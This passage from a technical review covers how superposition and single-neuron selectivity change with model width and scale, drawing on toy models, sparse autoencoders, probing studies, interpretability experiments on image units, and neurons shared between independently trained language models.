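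After training, most rows had a length close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its row was longer than 1/2, and they measured superposition by the fraction of features represented. With positive weight decay, this fraction was close to m/n, so the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. They call this weak superposition. With negative weight decay, the network represented nearly all its features even when n was far larger than m, which they call strong superposition. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

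### Weak superposition: the cost of dropped features

Suppose the network represents the k most common features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. The error on a dropped feature, whenever it is on, is the square of its strength, which averages 4/3. The loss is therefore

L = (4/3) Σᵢ>ₖ pᵢ

or 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features.

The effect of extra width then depends on how often each feature occurs in the data, and the loss follows a power law only when these frequencies do. If the frequency pᵢ is proportional to i^−1.2, k equals the width m, and the number of features is practically unlimited, the loss falls as m^−0.2, so doubling the width reduces it by only 13%.

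### Strong superposition: the cost of overlap

When the network keeps every feature, the loss comes mainly from interference. If only feature j is on, with strength 1, the readout for feature i receives Wᵢ·Wⱼ instead of zero, so its squared error is about (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². ReLU and the offsets b remove some of this error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they don't change how the error scales with width.

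There is a limit to how small these overlaps can be. The dot products of ν unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν at least m, form a ν × ν matrix. This matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, because the vectors span at most m dimensions. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is ν because every vector has length 1.

The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the table. For m numbers with a total of ν, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least ν²/m. The diagonal accounts for ν of this, leaving at least ν²/m − ν for the ν(ν − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their mean square is therefore at least

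κ² = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

and the largest overlap is at least κ. This result is known as the Welch bound. When ν is much larger than m, κ² is close to 1/m.

For 50,000 features, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, the bound gives:

| Width m | Smallest possible mean squared overlap | Typical overlap | Typical angle | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00098 | 0.031 | 88.2° | 1/50 |
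| 2,000 | 0.00048 | 0.022 | 88.7° | 1/25 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 90° | 1 |

Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halves the squared overlap between features, which also halves the loss from interference. But there are still 25 features per dimension, and each feature still overlaps with nearly all the others. Removing the overlap entirely would take 50,000 dimensions, one for each feature.

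In experiments with 10,240 features and strong superposition, the loss fell with width with an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law feature frequencies, 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential ones and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly decreasing ones. All three are close to the exponent of 1 that the overlap bound suggests.

The rule fails when the frequencies are very uneven. Only about m²/2 directions can all have overlaps near the bound, and Liu and colleagues found that common features occupied these directions while rarer ones overlapped more. If pᵢ is proportional to i^−(a+1), the features beyond rank m²/2 have a total frequency proportional to m^(−2a). The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2a, so a = 0.75 would give about 1.5. This pattern is empirical, because the team had not solved the toy model exactly.

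Randomly chosen directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, which is 0.001 at width 1,000 and barely above the minimum of 0.00098. Low overlap on average is therefore not a sign of careful organisation. In the toy model, training usually made the overlaps between common features more even than those between random directions, but the 1/m rule itself follows from having many directions in a limited space.

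This result only partly supports the capacity argument. Features overlap less in wider networks, which is one kind of order, but the improvement is spread thinly over all pairs of features and does not come from giving features separate places. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They add that models with equal loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in abilities such as reasoning.

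### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the output head, a matrix with one row per token. The dot product of a token's row with the last hidden state is that token's score. They treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction.

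They scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared dot products of all pairs of rows. The averages fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were "quite noisy" and the researchers did not fit a line. Before scaling, no row had a length near zero, so every token was represented, and there were many more tokens than dimensions. From this they concluded that the models were in strong superposition.

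They also measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^α + constant

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. For the Chinchilla models, they combined the published exponent for parameters with the rate at which parameters grew with width, and obtained 0.88 ± 0.06.

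Unlike the toy model, language models use a loss based on the probability assigned to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that when overlaps are small, the leading term that depends on width is still the squared overlap.

The loss measurements are consistent with the theory but don't establish it, because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, and the fit attributes the whole improvement to width. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) later separated the two effects by fitting one term proportional to 1/m and another to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. Both terms fitted the Chinchilla data well. The Pythia data agreed too, but covered too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive about width and depth.

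The overlap measurements are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues object in their survey that the test treats tokens as features and examines only the output head, so it cannot identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A token such as "the" is also quite different from a feature such as "this text is Python code". Random rows would have overlaps of about 1/m too, so such overlaps are little evidence of what training has done.

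Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, makes a related observation about token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. They start out nearly perpendicular because they are initialized randomly, and training largely preserves this. Across dozens of open models, larger ones tended to have smaller overlaps. But a second group, mostly of narrower models, had average cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, so their embeddings pointed in roughly similar directions. Nearly all of these models used the same matrix for input and output, so the overlaps in their output heads must also have been far above 1/m. Guha leaves open why larger models have smaller overlaps, and regards extending the finding from tokens to features as a hypothesis.

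### When extra width adds features

Liu and colleagues used negative weight decay to make the toy network keep all its features. *Emergent phases of superposition* examines what happens without negative weight decay. Its main experiments used 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at once, and varied the width.

Narrow networks represented some features and ignored others, even though all the features were equally useful. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width every feature had a direction. The critical width is proportional to E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number on at once. With n = 10,000 and E = 50, this expression is about 265. The critical width is that number multiplied by a constant that depends on how the features' strengths vary.

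This follows from comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from keeping it. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while keeping it adds loss through interference, which grows with the number of other active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. Below the critical width, keeping every feature would add more loss than dropping some, so the network drops some. Above it, keeping them all gives a lower loss, which falls as 1/m.

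The networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, so there was superposition both below and above the critical width. Below it, the number of features per dimension rose as the networks got wider. Above it, there were no more features to add, so the number per dimension fell.

So extra width first lets a network represent new features, and only afterwards reduces the overlap between existing ones. The capacity argument accounts for only the second effect. To know which effect matters more in a language model, we would need to know how many features text has in total and how many are active at once, and we know neither. In the toy model, uneven frequencies raise the critical width because the rarest features are the last to get a direction. If language has a nearly endless supply of rare features, a network might never be wide enough to represent them all.

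### Does superposition conflict with scaling laws?

Katta argues that superposition conflicts with scaling laws by comparing two networks with the same number of parameters and about the same loss. One is twice as wide as the other and has a quarter as many layers. In the earlier illustration, the deep network had 40 layers of width 1,000 and the shallow one had 10 layers of width 2,000. If each feature occupied a single layer, a million features came to 25 per dimension in the deep network and 50 in the shallow one.

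The contradiction comes from a result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is on for a fraction p of inputs, recovering n features requires a width of at least about n p ln(1/p). For p = 1/100, this allows up to roughly 22 features per dimension. Katta treats this lower bound as an equality, so sparsity fixes the number of features per dimension. Two networks with different numbers of features per dimension would then need features of different sparsity. Since a feature's sparsity depends only on the data, the two networks could not have the same features.

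The whole argument depends on this step, which fails because the compressed-sensing result gives only the maximum number of features that a given width can represent. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, networks of different widths represented the same features from the same data. The narrower networks had more features per dimension and higher loss.

The comparison also depends on Katta's assumption that each feature occupies only one layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so later layers can still read a feature that an earlier one wrote. If all million features were present in every layer, the deep network would be more crowded, with 1,000 features per dimension compared with 500 in the shallow one.

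Equal loss doesn't require equal overlap either, because two networks can have similar losses for different reasons. According to Liu and Gore, the best ratio of width to depth for the Chinchilla models is about 64, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. In the illustration, the deep network has a ratio of 25 and the shallow one has a ratio of 200. With Liu and Gore's fitted coefficients, limited width causes about 84% of the size-related loss in the deep network but about 39% in the shallow one, where limited depth causes most of it.

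Katta's concern that parameters limit what a network can compute, while width limits what it can represent, has some theoretical support. Shi and colleagues review a proof that a layer of width m can store exponentially many sparse features but that computing new ones takes far more resources. For certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to perform any task in the family can have at most about m²/log m outputs. This limit grows almost as fast as the number of parameters. However, it applies to whole families of tasks, and a network built for one task may need far fewer resources.

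### Frequent tasks can erase rare ones

The overlap theory describes networks after training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of interference in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. It occurs during training, and they call it gradient interference. Every batch of examples changes the weights, and changes that help with one task can undo what the network learned about another.

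The toy network learned a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task needed its own set of directions, and some directions were more important than others. The network had a shared hidden state of width m and could keep only m directions in total. It was linear, including the separate readout for each task, so it could not use superposition.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best such network keeps the m directions with the highest utility, defined as a task's frequency times the importance of the direction. Suppose task A makes up 95% of the data and task B makes up 5%, and each needs directions with importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first five utilities for A are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the first for B is 0.05. A network of width 4 uses all its dimensions for A, and a network of width 5 also learns the first direction for B. More data would not help the narrower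 network, because representing only A already gives the lowest loss possible at that width.

The same numbers explain what happens during training. A batch of task B may turn the narrow network's fourth direction towards B. This makes the network worse at A, and the next batches of A turn the direction back, because its utility is 0.059 for A and only 0.05 for B. Huang and colleagues describe this as an update-and-forget loop. In a wider network, B competes only with A's fifth direction, which has a utility of 0.038, so the network retains what it learns about B. Frequent tasks also produce weak updates once the network has learned them well, so what it has learned about rare tasks stays undisturbed for longer.

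To isolate forgetting, the researchers withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps and then presented all the missed examples in one enlarged batch, so the task's overall frequency was the same for every gap length. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned something about the task from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Longer gaps impaired learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

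Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, using the open OLMo training code. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the text: comparing two items in a hidden order, and adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The items were 100 randomly chosen tokens, so a model could not have learned the tasks from the rest of the text. The examples appeared at different frequencies, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

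Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and these models also solved pairs of items that had not appeared in training. In another experiment, the researchers inserted N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. The total number of examples stayed the same, but the loss on the task was higher when the gaps were long. This is good evidence that forgetting between examples limits learning, since a theory based only on the number of examples would predict no difference.

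To measure how much ordinary text disturbed the comparison task, they also computed the cosine between the update from ordinary text and the update that would most improve the task, using the first-layer neurons most involved in it. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and close to zero, with a spread of 0.02, in the billion-parameter model. Some of this difference may be due to geometry alone, because unrelated directions are closer to perpendicular in spaces with more dimensions.

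The experiments used only two artificial tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues present forgetting as one of several complementary reasons why larger models learn more. In their account, extra width lets a network keep rare tasks that a smaller one would lose. This again differs from the capacity argument, where extra width separates features that the smaller network already had.

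### Less interference is not localisation

Lower interference makes linear readout more accurate because other features contribute less to the result. It doesn't imply that each feature has its own neuron, since rotating the whole space can spread features over many neurons without changing their overlaps. The 1/m rule therefore holds equally well for localised and spread-out features.

Features can even become less localised as interference falls. If a feature direction of length 1 is spread evenly over m neurons, its component along each neuron has size 1/√m, which is about 0.032 at width 1,000 and 0.022 at width 2,000. In the wider network, the feature interferes less with other features but depends less on any single neuron.

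The OLMo experiments don't show localisation on neurons either. Huang and colleagues searched for subspaces of the hidden state that causally affect the models' answers, and traced the order of the items in the comparison task to a single direction, which can involve every coordinate of the hidden state. They selected particular neurons for the gradient measurements, but they did so in models of every size and did not test whether those neurons also served other purposes.

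### Measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders

For features other than tokens, there is no ready-made list of directions to compare. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction has its own unit in the SAE, called a latent.

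They add up how strongly each latent is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

or the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one latent has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

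Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The estimates correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. They then applied the method to the language model Pythia-70M. In one feed-forward layer, 21,000 latents were active, but the method counted only 5,600 effective features because many latents were rarely used. Elsewhere the paper reports a peak of about 10,000 for this layer, or twenty times the number of neurons.

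These totals are rough. When the penalty on activity was too weak, the SAE split single features into several, so the count kept rising with the number of latents. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and not treating the result as a literal count of features. Pythia-70M was their only ordinary language model, so they did not test whether superposition changes as language models grow.

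Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. In experiments with small networks and image classifiers of different widths, it left narrow networks with fewer effective features and wide ones with more. In the deepest layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the count rose up to fourfold.

Bereska and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because a feature has to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some are switched off. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also reduced the number of effective features by up to half, especially in narrow networks. They suggest that the redundant copies take up space that other features could have used. If so, a network can have less superposition even though its features are harder to find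 on individual neurons.

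## Selectivity of single neurons in small and large models

If the capacity argument is right, features that small networks spread over many neurons should be concentrated in one or a few neurons in larger networks. Three research groups tested versions of this prediction in 2023, and their results seemed to differ. In language models, single neurons became better detectors of chosen features, on average, as the models grew. In image models, people found the units of larger networks no easier to understand. When GPT-4 wrote explanations of language models' neurons, the explanations were worse for larger models.

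Researchers have since automated the image experiment, found a flaw in its design, and measured both the best neurons and randomly chosen ones in language models. Given this later work, the three results look mostly compatible.

### Probes that can use only a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probes, which detect a feature using at most k neurons in a layer, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use all of them. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with 256, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. If the score keeps improving as k rises, the feature is probably spread over several neurons.

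Trying every possible set of k neurons would take far too long, so to compare model sizes, the researchers worked down from 256 neurons to one. They trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained the probe on those and repeated the process. They scored each probe by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects).

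"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features of ten kinds, including the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, two-word phrases such as "social security", and facts about people such as their occupation. It used seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest had 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest had 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

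On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Facts about people, such as their occupation, had a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size. Probes for parts of speech and two-word phrases needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones. For other features the number varied with no clear pattern, and for some of the simplest properties of the text it was lowest in the smallest models. For a few features, no small set of neurons was enough. For example, a probe needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true from false completions of factual sentences with 90% accuracy.

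Gurnee and colleagues think two processes explain most of this. One is that networks learn common features first, as in the quantization model, so only larger networks get as far as the rarer ones. The other is splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In their example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

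Splitting lowers a single-neuron probe's score even though the neurons become more specific. Suppose three neurons each respond to one of these three kinds of capitals, and each kind makes up a third of the cases. The best single neuron then has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The small model's one broad neuron could score 1, and so could a probe that used all three narrow ones. The scores would look much the same if the three neurons held the feature in superposition. One way to tell the difference is to check which neurons are active together, because after a split only one of the three responds to any given word. Gurnee and colleagues explain the falling score by splitting, but they did not follow the capital-letters neuron from model to model in this way and left a closer study to future work.

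The extra neurons go either to features that the small model lacked or to finer versions of a feature that already had a neuron. Neither process is quite what the capacity argument predicts. The embeddings of small language models show a hint of the same thing. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, estimated how many features are active in each token's embedding and found that the number rises with the embedding's length, but more slowly.

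Some of the average gain may also come from having more neurons to search. If every neuron's accuracy at detecting a feature were a random draw from the same bell curve, the best of 12,288 neurons would typically be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 524,288 about 4.6. The larger model's best neuron would then be more accurate even if the model were no better organised. The steady results for parts of speech suggest that this effect is not overwhelming, but comparing best neurons can't rule it out.

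### Early layers, middle layers and deleted neurons

Selectivity depended on a neuron's layer as well as the network's size. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that could distinguish "social security" almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, such neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. In one case, three neurons in the same layer all responded to "social security" but mostly differed in what else they responded to, so the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

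Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases that share a neuron are never active together. This avoids the one case in which the octahedron failed. The neuron axes still mattered, since the best single neurons detected phrases better than random directions in the same layer.

A simple construction in the paper predicts that neurons in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The researchers measured this combination in all seven models and found it concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the layers. The largest model's extra neurons did not obviously reduce superposition in those layers.

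Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to one property of a whole text, such as being in French or a US patent document. One neuron in the billion-parameter model responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the code was in Go. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that each such feature reduces the loss enough to justify its own neuron.

They also stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the probe's negative examples to affect the score.

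Deleting a neuron shows how much the network depends on it. Setting a French neuron's activation to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8%. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%, one-fortieth as much. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a single neuron's influence shrank roughly in line with its share of the total. These are only two measurements, but by this test French is less localised in the larger model, even though one neuron is enough to detect it in both.

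Deleting the neurons for facts about people had very little effect on the models' answers about those people. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the models had either computed the facts elsewhere or stored them redundantly. A probe that finds a neuron reflecting a fact may therefore not have found where the model stores it.

All seven models belong to one family, and the largest is small by current standards.

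### People as judges of image units

Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random. In a convolutional image network, a unit is a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

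The experiment covered 767 units in nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The smallest model, GoogLeNet, was almost ten years old at the time and has 6.8 million parameters. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the unit came from. Neither a larger model nor a larger dataset made the units easier to understand. Units from the newest architectures were slightly harder to understand than GoogLeNet's, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy at classifying images varied much more, from about 60% to 85%.

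A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were among the most extreme in the dataset. The researchers repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and performance dropped sharply. Performance fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images.

The range of sizes was narrow. The largest image model had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with nearly 100 times for the Pythia models, and architecture often changed along with size. The team thought larger models were unlikely to change the results much. The test also assumes that features line up with individual units, so if a larger network represented a feature cleanly along a direction across many units, the test would not detect the improvement.

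Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic problem in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They suspected that participants could succeed by elimination, using the weakly activating images to work out what a unit does not respond to. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

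In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The order reverses when the scores are compared with the new baselines, which ResNet-50 exceeds by 23 points and ViT-B/32 by more than 26. Small differences between models in this kind of test therefore mean little, including the apparent decline since GoogLeNet. ViT-B/32 is also the larger model, so if baselines tend to be lower in larger models, the original scores could obscure a modest gain from size.

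Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two images with tasks in which participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so they did not have to correspond to single units. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored between 71 and 80. ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier of the same size, scored 86.

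The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on three vision tasks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six models even a correlation of −0.77 was not significant.

One comparison in the study comes close to varying size alone. ViT-S, a classifier of the same type as ViT-B but half as wide, scored 80 on the clicking task, while ViT-B scored 86. People's descriptions of ViT-B's features also agreed with one another somewhat more, though they matched the images no better. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but the results are consistent with some benefit from width when the test doesn't depend on single units.

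### An automated version for 835 models

Experiments with people are too expensive for testing hundreds of models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images would look to a person. The program compares each new image with the strongly and weakly activating examples and picks the new image that better fits the strong set. Its average scores for the nine original models correlated at 0.98 with the human scores. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, about the highest possible given the noise in the human data.

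They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5, but the models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The program imitates the same forced choice, so it probably has the elimination problem too, and the exact ranking deserves little weight.

In nearly every model, the best units scored around 0.95. The models differed mainly in how low their worst units scored, and some had a large group of units that scored close to chance.

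One finding favours the capacity argument. Units in relatively wide layers scored higher than units in narrow ones. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel note that this would be expected if width relieves superposition. However, they measured a layer's width relative to the rest of its network, so the result doesn't show that a wider network has clearer units than a narrower one. Depth may also explain the result, since later layers generally scored higher.

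They also followed a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They hypothesise that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. In this network, units became harder to understand as performance improved, and limited capacity cannot explain the trend because the network's size never changed.

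### Explanations written by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the whole procedure for text. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "words related to sport". It then predicts the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so it is 1 for a perfect explanation and about 0 for a useless one.

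The OpenAI team generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the great majority scored poorly. The team also explained neurons in models of other sizes. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a steep fall in scores as the explained model grows. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

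The method can give a selective neuron a low score. The neuron might respond to one precise property that no short English phrase captures. A larger model's neurons could therefore be just as selective as a smaller one's but score lower because they respond to subtler properties. The explainer was certainly part of the problem, because more capable explainers got higher scores and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so their explanations of the same neurons would probably score higher.

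An experiment on a single layer suggests that neurons were part of the problem too. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in the layer's activation space that GPT-4 could explain well. The directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions, since the search selected them for high scores. But it does show that GPT-4 could describe some of what the layer represented when it was given directions instead of individual neurons. Because the experiment covered only one layer, it doesn't show whether the gap between directions and neurons widens as models grow.

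*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) objects to this style of scoring more generally. Most automated measures check whether an explanation matches a neuron's activations, but not whether the network uses that information to produce its output. In the largest Pythia model, for example, deleting a French neuron had barely any effect, even though its activations matched its explanation.

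### The best neurons and the typical neuron

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group chose its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues chose features and looked for the best neuron for each. The image study drew its units at random, and Bills and colleagues covered every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Suppose a small model has 1,000 neurons, of which 20 are highly selective, and a large model has 10,000, of which 100 are. A researcher who starts from a list of features could find up to five times as many dedicated neurons in the large model. A researcher who picks neurons at random would find selective ones half as often in the large model, because they make up 1% of its neurons, compared with 2% in the small model.

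*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports such a decline on three of Gurnee and colleagues' feature collections: natural languages, programming languages and sources of text. For 1,000 random neurons from language models of each size, the study identified the feature that each neuron singled out most strongly and measured how far its response to that feature stood out from its response to everything else. The difference shrank as the models grew. Gurnee and colleagues had found better single-neuron detectors in larger models for some features, including programming languages, so selectivity can rise in the best neurons while it falls in the typical neuron on the same kind of data. Dravid and colleagues instead compare neurons that recur in independently trained models with the rest, and find that the selectivity of the two groups diverges with scale.

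The models in the language and image studies also barely overlap in size. The largest image model, with 89 million parameters, is only slightly bigger than the smallest Pythia model, which lacked dedicated neurons for many facts about people. If image models develop dedicated units for rare features only at larger sizes, the 2023 experiment used models too small to show them. The tests differ too. Probing requires only labelled examples to identify a neuron that detects Go code, whereas the image experiment required a person to work out what a unit responds to from a handful of pictures. A selective unit whose feature looks strange to people would therefore pass the probing test but fail the image test.

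It is also unclear whether networks benefit from selective neurons. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats the question as unsettled, citing one study in which making neurons less monosemantic improved performance and another in which monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity.

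## Neurons shared between independently trained models

Researchers who probe for a feature have to choose it first, and those who sample neurons at random mostly find ones that respond to several unrelated features. Comparing two models avoids both problems. If two neurons in networks trained from different random weights respond to the same inputs, they probably respond to a real pattern in the data. Dravid and colleagues counted such neurons in models of many sizes, which is the most direct measurement so far of how the organisation of single neurons changes with scale.

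### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The method comes from computer vision. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found neurons with matching responses in image models that had different architectures and tasks, including image generators.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random initial weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found the most correlated neuron in each of the other copies. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other copy's layers, so that the axes no longer corresponded to individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged across the other copies.

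Only 1–5% of neurons qualified as universal, but they usually had clear meanings. Many responded to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect if each responded to one rare feature.

The effect of model size was unclear. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but it had fewer universal ones, about 1,250 compared with about 1,530. But Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, had as low a share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer in larger models, but left the question open.

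*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the other neurons. The paper reports that removing all the non-universal neurons had minimal effect, which is surprising because they make up about 95% of the neurons.

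### Counting mutual best matches

Dravid and colleagues used a different rule. They ran the same inputs through two models and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match only if each has its highest correlation with the other. They called the matched neurons Rosetta neurons. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so Rosetta neurons can correlate more weakly than universal neurons do.

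The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The team compared them on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the team averaged activations over stretches of text that started and ended at token boundaries in both models.

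The vision experiments paired image generators with models that analyse images, such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. The models had up to 5 billion parameters, and the inputs were 50,000 generated images. In one check, generated images yielded about 93% as many matches as real images did.

Each point on a scaling curve came from two models of similar size. Some curves were stricter and required a neuron to match in a third model too. In every case the number of Rosetta neurons, R, was close to a power law in the number of neurons per model, N:

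R ≈ cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

An exponent below 1 means that the number of Rosetta neurons rises while their share of all neurons falls. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to about 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With α = 0.6, 50 times as many neurons gives 50^0.6 ≈ 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. At the ends of the range of α, the share would fall to about a seventh (α = 0.5) or just under a third (α = 0.7).

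Each curve has only three to six points, so a close fit is easy to get. The better evidence is that all ten curves gave exponents in the same range, though some of the curves share models.

Larger models in these families often differ from smaller ones in their training too. To isolate size, the team compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, after the same amount of training data at every size. The exponent was 0.68, and these were the counts at the end of training:

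| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The counts of shared neurons varied considerably early in training and had mostly settled after about 50 billion tokens, a sixth of the full run. The 410-million-parameter models shared 9,770 neurons after 2 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as at the end, so training models for longer does not steadily increase the number they share.

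Two control experiments suggest that the matching rule does not create the trend by itself. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number of matches did not grow systematically with network size. Shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other model's inputs left only about 20–100 matches, again with no clear trend.

### Selective neurons and a mixed majority

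Dravid and colleagues also found that Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons did not. They call this the neuron polarization effect.

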